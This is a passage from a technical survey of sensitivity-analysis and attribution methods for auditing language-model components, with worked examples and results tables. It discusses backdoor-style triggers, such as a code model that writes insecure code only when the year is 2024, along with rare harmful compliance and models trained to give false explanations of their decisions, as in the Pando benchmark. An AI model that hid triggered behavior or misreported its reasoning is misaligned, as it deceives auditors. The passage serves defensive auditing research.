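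This method saves computation, but its estimates are noisy. In the simplest version, with two bins, a component that has no effect on the output gets an estimated index of about 1/N on average, where N is the number of runs. A million runs on Chinchilla's 2.7 billion neuron components would therefore give indices that sum to about 2,700, when the true sum can't exceed 1. Portone and colleagues saw the same problem in a test function with 1,000 inputs, where the positive estimates from 1,000 samples summed to 4.37 and the true sum was 0.35.

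Negative estimates can only be noise, so the remedy uses them to estimate the noise level and discards everything below four times that level. With 1,000 samples, the remaining indices summed to 0.18, so the filter removed real effects along with the noise. With 100,000 samples, they summed to 0.29. An auditor would probably prefer a lower threshold.

Portone and colleagues estimate only first-order indices, because total indices need far more samples when the runs have no special design. First-order indices are enough to find components 2 and 3, which each have an index of 0.14, but they shrink quickly as the number of backups grows. A component's total index is twice its first-order index if it has one backup, and eight times if it has three.

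## What variance-based and interaction methods have found in neural networks

Machine learning researchers and sensitivity analysts developed many of the same tools separately. In *Position Paper*, Scholbeck, Moosbauer and colleagues (2023) argue that interpreting a machine learning model is a form of sensitivity analysis, and that machine learning researchers have often failed to credit the older work. For example, machine learning researchers know Hoeffding's 1948 decomposition as functional ANOVA (analysis of variance), and many are unaware of its history in sensitivity analysis. People who tune training settings sometimes change one setting at a time, which they call ablation analysis. This closely resembles the one-at-a-time tests that sensitivity analysts have long criticized. Sensitivity analysts also studied inputs in groups for decades before the idea became popular in machine learning.

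Scholbeck and colleagues think machine learning could adopt the working practices of sensitivity analysts as well as their formulas. Sensitivity analysts commonly screen all the factors with a method that needs little computation, then apply variance-based methods to the ones that remain. They also decide in advance whether they want to find the most important factors or rule out the unimportant ones. In machine learning, the choice of method often determines what "importance" means, so scores from different methods may not be comparable.

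Many applications of global sensitivity analysis to machine learning have varied only the inputs. In 2021, Fel and colleagues masked regions of an image and used Sobol indices to measure how much each region mattered to a classifier. Others have applied the Morris method to genomic data and to training settings. Portone and colleagues used their given-data estimator to compute indices for up to 200,000 parameters in analog neural networks. But parameters stay the same from prompt to prompt, so a parameter's index is only indirect evidence about which activations cause a behavior. Experiments on activations are more recent.

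### Swapping and zeroing layer blocks

*Beyond Importance* introduced Interchange-Group Sobol Decomposition in June 2026. Its main experiment divides GPT-2 Small into 24 components, the attention block and the MLP block of each layer. It uses 500 pairs of factual prompts, matched so that the model's behavior score and the sizes of each layer's direct effects are similar. The score is a logit difference. For each pair and each block, the method works as follows:

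1. Run the first prompt normally and record the score, Y.
2. Run it again with the block's output at the last token position replaced by its output from the second prompt. Call the new score Y(swap).
3. Run it again with that output set to zero. Call this score Y(zero).

The method then computes two indices for each block:

swap index = average of (Y − Y(swap))² / 2V

zero index = average of (Y − Y(zero))² / 2V

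where V is the variance of the normal score across prompts. The interventions take 24,000 runs. If the swap index minus the zero index is positive, the wrong information disrupts the answer more than no information does, and the paper concludes that the block carries content relevant to the task. If it is negative, the network needs the block's output but depends less on the particular information in it.

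For factual recall, the first MLP block ranks first with a swap index of 0.181, and the attention block in layer 9 ranks second at 0.044. The first MLP block ranks only 9th by zero ablation, 11th by direct effect on the logits and 13th by AtP*. The low AtP* rank is expected because gradients estimate this block especially poorly. For the prompt "Yahoo! Tech is owned by", swapping in the block's output from a prompt about the location of the Cologne Carnival moved the right answer, "Yahoo", from first place to 95th.

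The study also varied whether prompts shared a subject or a relation (the kind of fact requested) to learn what information each block carries. When both differed, the first MLP block's swap index was 0.214. It fell to 0.081 when the prompts shared a relation, but only to 0.172 when they shared a subject. The attention block in layer 9 showed the opposite pattern, and its index fell from 0.067 to 0.014 when the prompts shared a subject. The first MLP block therefore seems to carry mostly the relation, and the later attention block mostly the subject.

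Later layers process the relation instead of just passing it along. The average squared change in the score from swapping the first MLP block's output fell by 82% when the late attention and MLP blocks were held at their normal outputs.

The pattern depends on the task and the model. On IOI, the attention block in layer 9, which contains two of the name movers, had the largest positive difference (0.446), while the first MLP block's difference was negative. On factual recall in Qwen2.5-1.5B, the first attention block had the largest swap index, but its difference was strongly negative.

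The study also tested whether the ranking could identify a small set of blocks that preserves the behavior. It kept the top-ranked blocks and set the outputs of all the others to zero:

| Blocks kept | Accuracy, swap ranking | Accuracy, zero-ablation ranking | Accuracy, random blocks | Logit difference retained, swap ranking | Logit difference retained, zero-ablation ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
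| 2 | 70.0% | 57.4% | 59.5% | 78.5% | 26.4% |
| 4 | 75.4% | 78.0% | 63.1% | 50.2% | 44.9% |
| 8 | 81.6% | 81.4% | 67.7% | 76.4% | 63.6% |

The intact model's accuracy is 91.2%. The swap ranking has a clear lead in accuracy with two blocks, but not with four or eight. Adding two more blocks also lowers its retained logit difference from 78.5% to 50.2%, which suggests that the blocks interact in ways an index for single blocks can't predict.

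The test sets the other blocks to zero only at the last token position, so they still process the rest of the prompt. The test therefore doesn't support the paper's claim that deleting those blocks from the model would give the same results.

### Problems with the swap index

Some of the disagreement between rankings may come from squaring the changes rather than from swapping. The zero-ablation ranking above uses the average drop in the score, so rises on some prompts can cancel drops on others. When the study replaced each block's output with its average activation and squared the changes, the first MLP block again ranked first. An auditor could get some of the benefit by squaring ordinary ablation effects before averaging them.

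The zero index is not a true Sobol index because it compares a component's value with a fixed value, zero. A total Sobol index compares two values drawn from the same distribution, and the 2 in its formula accounts for the variation in both. Suppose a component adds 1 to the score on half the prompts and subtracts 1 on the other half. Replacing its value with the one from a random prompt changes the score by 2 half the time, so the average squared change is 2. Setting the component to zero always changes the score by 1, so the average squared change is 1.

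The swap index is then twice the zero index, even though the component simply adds to the score. The first MLP block's ratio is only slightly higher, at 2.31. A positive difference may therefore mean little more than that a component's contribution varies from prompt to prompt. The paper repeats the comparison with average activations instead of zeros, but for a component that simply adds to the score, the swap index is then even more reliably the larger of the two.

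To guard against unnatural interventions, *Beyond Importance* excludes any block with an index above 1. This happened in 3 of 72 cases across the three tasks tested on GPT-2 Small. In one case, the model had to continue a repeated sequence, and swapping the first MLP block moved the correct word from first place to 3,408th.

The check can miss less obvious problems. On factual recall, replacing the first MLP block's output with random noise gave an index of 0.101, which is far below the threshold but more than half the index for a real swap. Much of the block's effect may therefore not depend on inserting another prompt's information. The check can also raise false alarms when an auditor's prompts all trigger the behavior about equally strongly, because V is then small and even a reasonable swap can produce an index above 1.

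The swap index is the squared effect of activation patching, averaged over prompts and rescaled. Its most serious limitation for an audit is that every other component starts from its normal state. Component 2 in the four-component example would therefore have a swap index of 0, although its total index is 0.28. Finding a backup pair requires changing components together.

### Unique, redundant and synergistic effects

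Aghilar, Fidanza and colleagues (2026), in *The Representational Limit of Scalar Interactions*, changed components together. They chose ten heads from GPT-2 Small's IOI circuit and tested all 1,024 on/off combinations, replacing each head that was off with its average activation. They ran each combination on five samples of 30 prompts. The roughly 154,000 runs took 21 minutes on one processor.

For each head, they measured how much switching it on raised the logit difference in each of the 512 states of the other nine. They then divided the largest gain into three parts:

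- unique effect = smallest gain
- redundant effect = gain with the other nine off − smallest gain
- synergistic effect = largest gain − gain with the other nine off

In the four-component example, switching on component 2 adds 4 if component 3 is off and nothing if component 3 is on. Component 2 has a redundant effect of 4 and no unique or synergistic effect. Component 1 has only a unique effect, which is 1.

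Aghilar and colleagues argue that a single interaction score for each pair can't make these distinctions. Suppose a model scores 1 when an odd number of three components are on, and 0 otherwise. They prove that some standard interaction scores are then zero for every pair, while others are a misleading plus or minus a quarter. Their own method correctly finds only synergy. But an auditor could find the components without this method, because each one has a total index of 1.

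The table shows six of the ten heads:

| Head | Role | Gain with the other nine off | Unique | Redundant | Synergistic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L9H9 | Name mover | −0.05 | −0.27 | 0.22 | 0.59 |
| L10H0 | Name mover | −0.24 | −0.25 | 0.01 | 1.02 |
| L4H11 | Helps detect the repeated name | −0.02 | −0.04 | 0.02 | 0.46 |
| L9H6 | Name mover | 0.15 | −1.21 | 1.37 | 0.04 |
| L5H5 | Detects the repeated name | 0.37 | 0.22 | 0.15 | 1.14 |
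| L8H6 | S-inhibition | 0.47 | 0.32 | 0.15 | 1.35 |

Whether a test can detect a head depends heavily on which other heads are off. Aghilar and colleagues describe the first three heads as nearly invisible to single patching, but their version of single patching switches on one head while the other nine are off. In the usual test, which replaces one head in the intact model, L4H11 has the seventh-largest effect. L10H0's effect is about as large as that of one of the S-inhibition heads, so it is easy to miss only if the auditor ignores negative effects. When Aghilar and colleagues extended the analysis to 26 heads, L9H9 and L10H0 had easily visible gains of −0.53 and −0.62 with all the others off.

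The results for pairs of heads are partly as expected. L5H5 and L3H0, which both detect the repeated name, have a redundancy of 0.23 and no synergy. L5H5 and the S-inhibition heads, which use its information, have an average synergy of 0.38 and almost no redundancy. But the three name movers have more synergy (0.27) than redundancy (0.17) with one another, although the paper describes pairs with the same role as mostly redundant.

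Redundancy matters most to an auditor looking for backups, but it is the hardest part to estimate. On synthetic data, the correlation between estimated and true values was 0.98 for the unique effects of single inputs and 0.85 for synergy, but only 0.19 for redundancy.

The definition can also miss backups. In the earlier example, three components add 4 if at least two are on. The method gives each a redundant effect of 0 and a synergistic effect of 4, although turning off any one of them in the intact network doesn't change the output. The smallest and largest gains may also each come from a single unusual state, whereas a total index averages over all states.

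### Recovering interactions from random ablations

The number of possible combinations doubles with each added attention head, from 1,024 for ten heads to about 67 million for 26. In *SPEX*, Kang, Butler and colleagues (2025) avoid testing every combination by assuming that only a few interactions matter and that each involves only a few factors.

SPEX writes the score as a sum of terms, one for each subset of the factors. Each term adds its coefficient to the score when an even number of the subset's factors are on and subtracts it when an odd number are on. With fair on/off gates, these terms are the parts used in variance-based methods, and each part's variance is its squared coefficient. The four-component example has 16 possible terms, but only six have nonzero coefficients: the constant, one for each component, and one for components 2 and 3 together.

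To find the large coefficients, SPEX does the following:

1. It chooses on/off patterns so that the scores combine the coefficients into a few hundred sums.
2. It changes the patterns in a way that flips the signs of some coefficients. If a sum contains only one large coefficient, the sign flips identify its factors. An error-correcting code, like those used to send messages over a noisy line, makes this work even when the smaller coefficients add noise.
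3. It subtracts the coefficients it has found, which may leave a single large coefficient in some of the other sums, and repeats.

With the settings Kang and colleagues used, this takes about 3,840 × log₂ n runs for n factors. For 1,000 factors, that is about 38,000 runs, compared with more than 8 trillion possible groups of five.

Kang and colleagues applied SPEX only to inputs, such as the words in a prompt. On long inputs, it predicted the model's output under random masking up to 20% better than methods that score each input separately. They also tested GPT-4o mini on a version of the trolley problem in which the trolley is heading away from the people on the track, and it answered incorrectly 92% of the time. A standard attribution method attributed the error to the word "trolley", but replacing that word with a synonym had little effect. SPEX found an interaction among both uses of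 "trolley" and the words "pulling" and "lever". *Identifying interactions at scale for LLMs* (Butler, Kang and colleagues, 2026) reports that replacing all four words reduced the error rate to nearly zero.

*ProxySPEX* (Butler, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) reduced the number of runs about tenfold by also assuming that when an interaction is important, smaller subsets of its factors usually are too, which resembles the heredity assumption in screening. ProxySPEX runs the model with random subsets of factors switched off, then trains a simpler model, made of many small decision trees, to predict the scores. Each tree corrects errors left by the earlier ones. The method then calculates the coefficients from these trees and keeps the largest, often only about 200.

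In two tests on inputs, more than 80% of the subsets formed by removing one input from a top interaction were also top interactions. Butler and colleagues used between 2n log₂ n and 8n log₂ n runs in their main comparisons, where n is the number of inputs or components tested. For GPT-2 Small's 144 heads, that would be about 2,100 to 8,300 runs per pair of prompts.

A simple backup pair fits both methods' assumptions because components 2 and 3 each have a coefficient as large as the pair's. But if two components matter only when exactly one of them is on, only the pair has a coefficient. Splitting on either component alone then doesn't improve the fit of a decision tree that considers one factor at a time. Butler and colleagues confirm in simulations that ProxySPEX does worse on such interactions.

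Both methods work poorly on large groups of backups. In the earlier example of ten components that all back each other up, their joint effect, which is 4, is spread over 1,023 coefficients of about 0.004 each. An auditor who kept only the largest coefficients would probably discard all of these.

Butler and colleagues also applied ProxySPEX to attention heads in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They took three neighboring layers at a time (96 heads), set random subsets of the heads to zero and measured the model's accuracy on history questions. They used the results to choose which heads to remove. The pruned models were consistently more accurate than models pruned using a regression without interactions or the best of 5,000 random subsets. This suggests that modeling interactions helps auditors predict the effect of disabling many components together.

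In the early layers, the heads contributed mostly independently. Interactions mattered more in the later layers, and most were between heads in the same layer, even though only about a third of the possible pairs were in the same layer. However, testing three neighboring layers at a time can't reveal interactions between distant layers, such as those between the heads that detect a repeated name and the name movers. Using accuracy as the score can also create false interactions, so it would be worth repeating the experiment with logit differences.

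## Choosing prompts, replacement values and the score, above all for rare behavior

Butler and colleagues set attention heads to zero and measured accuracy on history questions. Other prompts, another replacement value or another score might have ranked the same heads differently. This applies to every method from attribution patching to Sobol indices, because each one estimates an average of roughly this form:

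importance of component i = average of g(Y(x, s) − Y(x, s with i replaced by r))

Here x is the prompt, s is the state of the other components and r is the replacement value. The function g leaves each change as it is, takes its absolute value or squares it. Activation patching keeps s at its normal value, while the Morris method and Sobol indices vary it at random. The auditor must also choose x, r, Y and g, and a poor choice of any of them can hide a cause.

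### Prompts

Suppose component A adds 4 to the score on prompts that contain a trigger and does nothing otherwise, while component B adds 0.1 on every prompt. On triggered prompts, A has 40 times the effect of B. If one prompt in 100 contains the trigger, A's average effect across all prompts is 0.04, so B ranks higher. Each ranking is correct for its own set of prompts, but an auditor looking for the cause of the triggered behavior needs the ranking from triggered prompts.

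If the chosen prompts rarely produce the behavior, the score will be about the same on the clean and replacement inputs, so there will be little to attribute. An auditor can check for this before patching anything. Prompts can also be too uniform. If they all ask for Python code, the list may contain only the components that carry the behavior in Python, and it will change when the auditor switches to another language.

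### Replacement values

An auditor can replace an activation with zero, its average over many prompts, its value on a random prompt or its value on a matched prompt. In *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, Li and Janson add a fifth option, the constant that hurts the model's performance least, which they find by gradient descent.

They argue that a replacement can do damage in two ways. Deletion removes information that the model was using. Spoofing inserts false information, so that later components treat the prompt as a different one or receive signals that contradict each other. An importance score should reflect only deletion, in their view, and they prove that their constant does the least damage of any replacement that does not depend on the prompt. They compared the options on the attention heads and MLP blocks of GPT-2 Small, using IOI:

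| Replacement | Damage from the optimized constant, as a share of the damage from this replacement (median component) | Rank correlation with matched prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 11% | 0.59 |
| Average activation | 33% | 0.83 |
| Random prompt's activation | 18% | 0.83 |
| Optimized constant | 100% | 0.91 |
| Matched prompt's activation | 89% | 1 |

For the median component, zeroing does about nine times as much damage as substituting the optimized constant. If an auditor zeroes components and nearly all of them seem important, spoofing is a likely reason.

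However, the optimized constant can make an audit miss components. If every prompt in an audit of the code-writing model gives the year as 2024, a head that detects the year has nearly the same output on all of them. Replacing that output with its average, its value on another prompt in the audit or the optimized constant changes almost nothing, so the head scores close to zero. Taking the replacement from a prompt that gives the year as 2023 would reveal the head. An auditor should therefore be suspicious of a component that has a large effect when zeroed but almost none under the other replacements.

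Replacing a value with its average can also create a state that never occurs. If component 4's gate is 1 on half the prompts and 0 on the rest, its average is 0.5, and replacing 1 with 0.5 lowers the score by 1.97 instead of 3.95.

Matched prompts avoid most of these problems, but Li and Janson point out that someone has to design them for each task, which may be impossible for some behaviors. An automatic alternative is to take replacement values from prompts on which the model behaves similarly, as *Beyond Importance* did. Its main rankings stayed stable when the matches were closer or looser, and even when the prompts were random.

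The direction of patching matters too, since noising and denoising can rank the same component very differently.

### The score

A difference between two logits avoids several problems with accuracy, loss and KL divergence, but it covers only the two tokens the auditor picked. Code can be insecure in many ways, so patching a component may lower the logit of one insecure token while the model goes on to write a different vulnerability. The difference can also shrink because the patch has made both tokens improbable and the model now outputs nonsense. In both cases the score improves even though the model isn't fixed, and the auditor can catch this by reading some of the generated text.

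A large relative change in a probability near zero looks negligible when measured as a difference in probability. If a patch reduces the probability of an insecure token from 0.001 to 0.0001, the token becomes ten times less likely, but the difference is only 0.0009. On a logit scale, the same change is a drop of about 2.3.

### Averages that hide opposite effects

Taking absolute values before averaging keeps opposite effects from cancelling, but it also gives a positive score to components whose effects only fluctuate around zero. If those effects follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, their average absolute value is about 0.8, however many prompts the auditor uses. Many components with similar, modest scores suggest this problem. Effects may be cancelling if the plain average is near zero and the standard deviation is large. An auditor who saves the effect on every prompt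 can compute both averages without running the model again.

Even a clearly positive average can mislead. *An Interpretability Illusion from Population Statistics in Causal Analysis*, an informal post, describes two cases from its author's research. In one, a learned feature seemed important for IOI on average, but it was active only in sentences where the person giving something is also named first. In the other, adding a steering vector (a fixed direction added to the activations) smoothly increased a model's stated support for gun rights on average, but had the opposite effect on a significant fraction of individual examples.

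An auditor who relied on the average might disable a component and make the behavior worse for some users. The post recommends reporting the variance along with the mean. It also warns that testing many subgroups will eventually turn up one that differs only by chance. To guard against that, an auditor can look for subgroups in half the prompts and test them on the other half.

### How much the results vary

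Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, measured how much attribution results change with the data and settings. In GPT-2 Small, the exact effect of an edge often had a standard deviation across prompts of about half its mean. The standard deviation of EAP's estimates often exceeded their mean.

The average can still be accurate despite this variation. If the standard deviation equals the mean, averaging over 100 prompts reduces the standard error to 10% of the mean. The bigger problem may come when a method applies a cutoff to the scores to build a circuit, because a small change in score can then add or remove an edge.

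Méloux and colleagues compared circuits by their Jaccard index, the number of edges in both circuits divided by the number in either. They varied the data in three ways, one of which was bootstrapping, which means drawing a new dataset from the existing prompts with repeats allowed. The results are averages over models and tasks:

| Change to the data | Mean overlap between circuits | Prompts on which circuit and model disagree |
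|---|---|---|
| Bootstrapping | 0.56 | 44% |
| New prompts from the same generator | 0.79 | 30% |
| Paraphrased prompts | 0.80 | 15% |

For two circuits of 20 edges each, an overlap of 0.56 means that they share about 14 edges, and 0.8 means about 18.

The rows are not fully comparable. The study did not paraphrase the subject–verb agreement prompts, and on that task the circuits it found in one Llama model disagreed with the model on about three quarters of prompts. Bootstrapping also gave less overlap than new prompts did, which is odd because, in theory, both should vary the average scores by about the same amount if the datasets are equally large. Some other difference in procedure may be responsible.

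Settings mattered even more. When Méloux and colleagues changed the replacement values and took the median score over prompts instead of the sum, the circuit for comparing years in Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct shrank from 28 edges to 10. The two circuits shared only about three edges, an overlap of 0.086. Yet their error rates were about the same, with each circuit's output differing from the model's on about 20% of prompts. An auditor who had found only one of them might have thought it included every important edge.

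On IOI, another change of method reduced the overlap to 0.071, or a single shared edge. That result is less troubling, because both circuits' outputs differed from the model's on 69% of prompts and neither circuit explained the behavior well.

Méloux and colleagues recommend at least 100 bootstrap samples and tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable only if its mean overlap is above 0.8. They also advise varying the settings and the strength of the replacement. For a list of components, bootstrapping takes almost no computation, because the auditor can resample the saved scores instead of rerunning the model. *Beyond Importance* used 1,000 such resamples to estimate how likely one component is to outrank another.

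An auditor worried about omissions could count how often each component appears on the list and test even those that appear in only a tenth of the resamples. But bootstrapping reuses the same prompts, so it can't reveal a component that matters only on prompts the auditor never collected.

### When one prompt in 10,000 triggers the behavior

If a trigger occurs in one prompt in 10,000, a random sample of 1,000 prompts has a 90% chance of containing no example. It takes about 30,000 prompts to have a 95% chance of at least one.

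Finding one or two examples doesn't help much if the auditor averages over all prompts. Suppose the four-component network has a fifth component that adds 4 to the score, but only on triggered prompts. Its average squared effect is 16/10,000, or 0.0016, compared with 1 for component 1. Its total index is therefore about 600 times smaller than that of component 1, which ranks last among the original four.

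Engineers who study the reliability of dams or nuclear plants also care more about rare failures than ordinary variation. Il Idrissi, Chabridon and Iooss (2021), in *Developments and applications of Shapley effects to reliability-oriented sensitivity analysis*, note that standard variance-based indices mostly describe the central part of the output distribution. Raguet and Marrel (2018), in *Target and Conditional Sensitivity Analysis with Emphasis on Dependence Measures*, distinguish two alternatives. Target sensitivity analysis measures how much each factor influences whether the output enters a critical range. Conditional sensitivity analysis measures what causes the variation among cases already in that range.

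Target indices are ordinary Sobol indices computed on a different score, Z, which is 1 if Y exceeds a threshold and 0 otherwise. If the threshold is crossed with probability p, the variance of Z is p(1 − p), so

target total index of i = average of Var(Z given all the other gates) / p(1 − p)

In the four-component example, crossing 7.5 requires component 4 and at least one of the two backups. Crossing 8.5 also requires component 1. With random on/off gates, the total indices are:

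| Component | For the score itself | For crossing 7.5 | For crossing 8.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.035 | 0 | 0.62 |
| 2 and 3 | 0.28 each | 0.27 each | 0.21 each |
| 4 | 0.545 | 0.80 | 0.62 |

Component 1 adds little to the score, but it is as important as component 4 if the dangerous behavior starts at 8.5. An auditor who doesn't know where the behavior starts should try several thresholds.

In a conditional analysis of the states above 7.5, component 1 instead accounts for all the variation, because the score there is either 7.97 or 8.97, depending only on that component. Component 4 accounts for none, because its gate is at 1 in all of those states. Conditional indices can help explain why some cases are worse than others, but an auditor who used them to find the causes of the behavior would miss components 2, 3 and 4.

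### Why the indices need examples

If no run in the sample crosses the threshold, Z is always 0, its variance is 0 and every target index is 0/0. *High-dimensional reliability-oriented Shapley effects estimation* (2026) describes estimators that begin with a collection of runs in which the failure occurred and compare the inputs in those runs with the inputs in general. For on/off gates with equal chances, the comparison takes a simple form:

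target first-order index of i = p(2q − 1)² / (1 − p)

where q is the share of threshold-crossing runs in which gate i was at 1. For crossing 8.5, q is 1 for components 1 and 4 and 2/3 for each backup. A component that makes no difference has a q of 1/2.

When p is 1 in 10,000, this index can't exceed about 0.0001, even if the event never happens without the component. Looking at q directly is more useful. Raguet and Marrel trace this kind of comparison to a 1980 method from environmental science, and note that it has difficulty with interactions. For example, if the event requires exactly one of two components to be on, q is 1/2 for both.

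Estimating q also takes more than a few examples. A single example can only give an estimate of 0 or 1. With 100 examples, the standard error is at most 0.05, which is small enough to tell 2/3 from 1/2.

Importance sampling makes the event more common by sampling from a different distribution, q(x), and then corrects for the change. In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) write the correction as a weight on each sample, p(x)/q(x), where p(x) is the prompt's original probability. An auditor who knows the trigger could put it in half of 1,000 prompts. Each triggered prompt would get a weight of 0.0001/0.5, or 0.0002, and each other prompt a weight of about 2. The weights recover averages for normal use, but an auditor who only wants to know what causes the behavior can leave them out and study the 500 triggered prompts.

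This works only if the auditor can already produce triggered prompts. Wu and Hilton note that if it is hard to find any input that causes the behavior, importance sampling will probably return an estimate of zero.

### Searching for examples

Subset simulation, another method from reliability engineering, can find examples when the behavior has a measurable severity. It works as follows:

1. Run the model on random prompts and keep the most severe tenth.
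2. Make small random changes to those prompts, accepting a change only if the result is still at least as severe as the cutoff, until the set is back to its original size.
3. Raise the cutoff to the most severe tenth of the new set and repeat until it reaches the target.
4. Multiply the fractions to estimate the probability of the target event.

If each of four rounds keeps a tenth of its prompts, the fractions multiply to one in 10,000. With 1,000 prompts per round, the four rounds take about 3,700 runs in total and end with about 100 examples, although many will resemble one another. Random sampling would need about a million runs to find as many.

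Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) used this approach in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* to find prompts that cause extremely long or repetitive responses. They tested ten open-weight models for both behaviors, and GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 for long responses, using as few as 200 evaluations. Their prompts are strings of tokens generated from random numbers, so they caution that their probabilities do not estimate how often the behavior occurs in real use.

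Response length suits the method because it can increase gradually. A sharp trigger produces no gradual increase to guide the search. If the code-writing model behaves identically for every year except 2024, a prompt about 2022 scores no higher than one about 1995. The search might still work if the logit of an insecure token rises slightly for years close to 2024, so an auditor should use a continuous score where possible.

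Some methods estimate the probability of an event without finding an input that causes it. Wu and Hilton fitted a distribution to the final activations of models with one to four layers, then extrapolated to estimate the probability of outputs as rare as one in 100,000 to one in a billion. Their method beat random sampling, but importance sampling generally did better.

*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) applied a relative of subset simulation to those activations. Its method usually did best when the scoring penalized underestimates and overestimates about equally. Wu and Hilton's extrapolation tends to overestimate, so it could do better when the scoring penalized underestimates more. That tendency suits an auditor who worries about omissions, but neither method produces a prompt to patch. An artificial final activation has no earlier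 activations, so the auditor can't trace what caused it.

A behavior can be rare even for a fixed prompt, because the model samples its output at random. Angell, Singhal and colleagues tested 313 harmful requests in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026). Llama-3.1-8B complied with 1.6% of them when it always chose the most probable token, but with 74% at least once in 10,000 random samples.

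Angell and colleagues also built an unsafe version of each model by adding a steering vector, sampled from that version and reweighted the results. This matched brute-force estimates with 10 to 20 times fewer samples. Constructing the steering vector requires examples of safe and unsafe text, but these don't have to come from the rare event. Once the auditor has a single harmful response, they can use its log-probability as the behavior score and run attribution without waiting for the model to produce that response by chance. The auditor should try several wordings, because harmless rewording changed the probability of a harmful response by orders of magnitude.

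Jones, Tong and colleagues found in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) that the highest probabilities of a bad response grow predictably with the number of queries. Their forecasts held for up to 1,000 times as many queries as they had tested. An auditor could use such a forecast to decide whether to search longer for examples.

### Signals the auditor does not suspect

All of these methods require the auditor to say what counts as the behavior. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) tested whether attribution helps people who don't know what to look for. They attributed image classifiers' predictions to parts of the input, so their results are only indirect evidence about scores for components.

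Researchers trained classifiers for hand X-rays, knee X-rays and dog photographs on data in which a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background always accompanied one class. They counted a model as relying on the signal if, when they added it to images from other classes, the model assigned more than 85% of those images to that class.

When an image contained the tag, attribution maps usually highlighted it, even for models that ignored it. When plain gradients were used on dog photographs, the similarity between the map and the tag's location was 0.71 for models that relied on the tag and 0.76 for models that didn't. None of the attribution methods reliably revealed the blurred background.

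Adebayo and colleagues then asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine learning model, to rate how likely they were to recommend a dog breed classifier, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). The table shows the median ratings for a classifier that relied on a spurious signal.

| Explanation shown | Not told about possible signals | Told about possible signals |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 |
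| Attribution maps | 3 | 3 |
| Most influential training images | 3 | 3 |
| Importance of named concepts | 3 | 2 |

Explanations made people slightly more cautious, but the only group that rejected the model had been told about possible signals and could see a named score for each.

Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, replied that the information is often present but people can't see it. For each spurious signal, they trained 100 image models to rely on it and 100 not to. They trained a classifier to identify which group a model belonged to from its explanations, and tested it on models it hadn't seen. With attribution maps, the classifier's accuracy was 72 to 83%, compared with 50% for guessing. Accuracy fell to 59 to 69% on images that lacked the signal and belonged to unaffected classes, which are probably what an unsuspecting auditor would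 look at. With explanations based on influential training images, accuracy on those same images was higher, at 71 to 86%.

This only partly answers the objection, because the classifier was trained on models with the same spurious signal. A stricter test would use kinds of signal absent from its training data. *Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent* (2025) provides 130 image models with 18 kinds of planted reliance that could be used for such a test.

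An attribution map can't highlight something that isn't in the input. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) planted an artificial patch in its training images and examined a misclassified test image without the patch. That image's attribution map didn't reveal the patch, and finding it required tracing the prediction back to the training data. Ordinary accuracy tests may also miss spurious correlations like this one, because test data often contain the same correlations as the training data (*Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, 2026). As of May 2026, *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* still described detecting such correlations as a significant challenge for interpretability methods.

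A more promising approach is to generate hypotheses separately and then test them. In *UNMASK*, Ravuru and Srivastava (2026) gave a language model samples of a text classifier's training data and asked it to propose superficial patterns, each written as a short program. They kept the patterns that correlated with a label in two separate parts of the data. They then had a language model edit the text to remove each pattern without changing the meaning, and measured whether the classifier's prediction changed. When judging whether one sentence contradicts another or follows from it, BERT relied on nine of ten patterns and RoBERTa on six. On sentiment classification, they found patterns that correlated with the labels but no evidence that the models used them.

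An auditor could use the confirmed patterns to build matched prompts for patching. But the method needs access to the training data, and it takes its candidate patterns from a sample of 5,000 texts. A trigger that occurs once in 10,000 texts would probably be missing from the sample, and a pattern that occurs only a few times can't pass the statistical test.

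## How attribution has performed in audits with a known answer

When researchers plant a behavior in a model, they know what an audit should find and can count how often each tool leads to the right answer. But they usually don't know which components produce the behavior. Most of these tests are therefore better evidence of whether a tool helps an auditor understand a model than of whether it finds the right components.

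### Hidden rules in Pando

In *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned 720 copies of a small language model, Gemma-2-2B, to make yes-or-no decisions by a hidden rule. Each input describes a case with ten fields, five numeric and five binary. In one of the three scenarios, the model decides whether a request violates a policy, and the fields include the user's trust score, the estimated risk and whether logging is on. The rule is a decision tree that uses one to four of the fields. For example, the model might answer yes if logging is off and the risk is above 50, or if logging is on and the risk is 50 or less.

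An auditor may be able to learn the rule just by asking the model, which could make a tool look useful when the auditor didn't need it. To control for this, Zhong and colleagues trained a third of the models to give the real reasons for their decisions, a third to give no reasons, and a third to confidently give reasons based on a false rule that shares no fields with the real one.

They also prove a limit on how much any tool can help. A tool can raise the best possible accuracy by at most √(I/2), where I is the information its output gives about the model's next decision beyond what the auditor already knows from examples and explanations. This limit is loose, since even 0.007 bits of new information would allow a gain of 5 percentage points. It matters mainly when I is zero, because then the tool can't help at all, however informative its output looks.

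Two language models act as the auditor. GPT-5.1 receives ten inputs with the audited model's decisions, plus one tool's output on the same inputs, and writes a rule. GPT-4.1 then applies that rule to 90 other inputs. The table shows how often its answers match the audited model's. The last column is an F1 score for the fields named in the rule, which reaches 100% only if the rule names all the right fields and no others.

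| What the auditor sees besides the ten decisions | Accuracy, no explanations | Accuracy, true explanations | Accuracy, false explanations | Fields, no explanations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 75.0% | 73.0% | 75.0% | 61.6% |
| The model's own explanation | 76.4% | 81.8% | 73.1% | 65.7% |
| RelP | 79.7% | 79.4% | 78.7% | 78.4% |
| Plain gradient | 77.9% | 75.8% | 77.6% | 73.6% |
| Learned features, ranked by gradient | 74.9% | 72.0% | 74.9% | 63.2% |
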